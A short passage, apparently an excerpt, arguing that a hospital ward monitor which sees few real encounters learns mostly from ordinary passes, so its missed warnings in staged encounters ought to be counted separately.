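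On the ward, only one outcome in a hundred would come from an encounter, so such a monitor would learn mainly from ordinary passes. A hospital that relies on one should keep testing it with staged encounters, and count the warnings it misses in those encounters separately from the ones it misses on ordinary passes.
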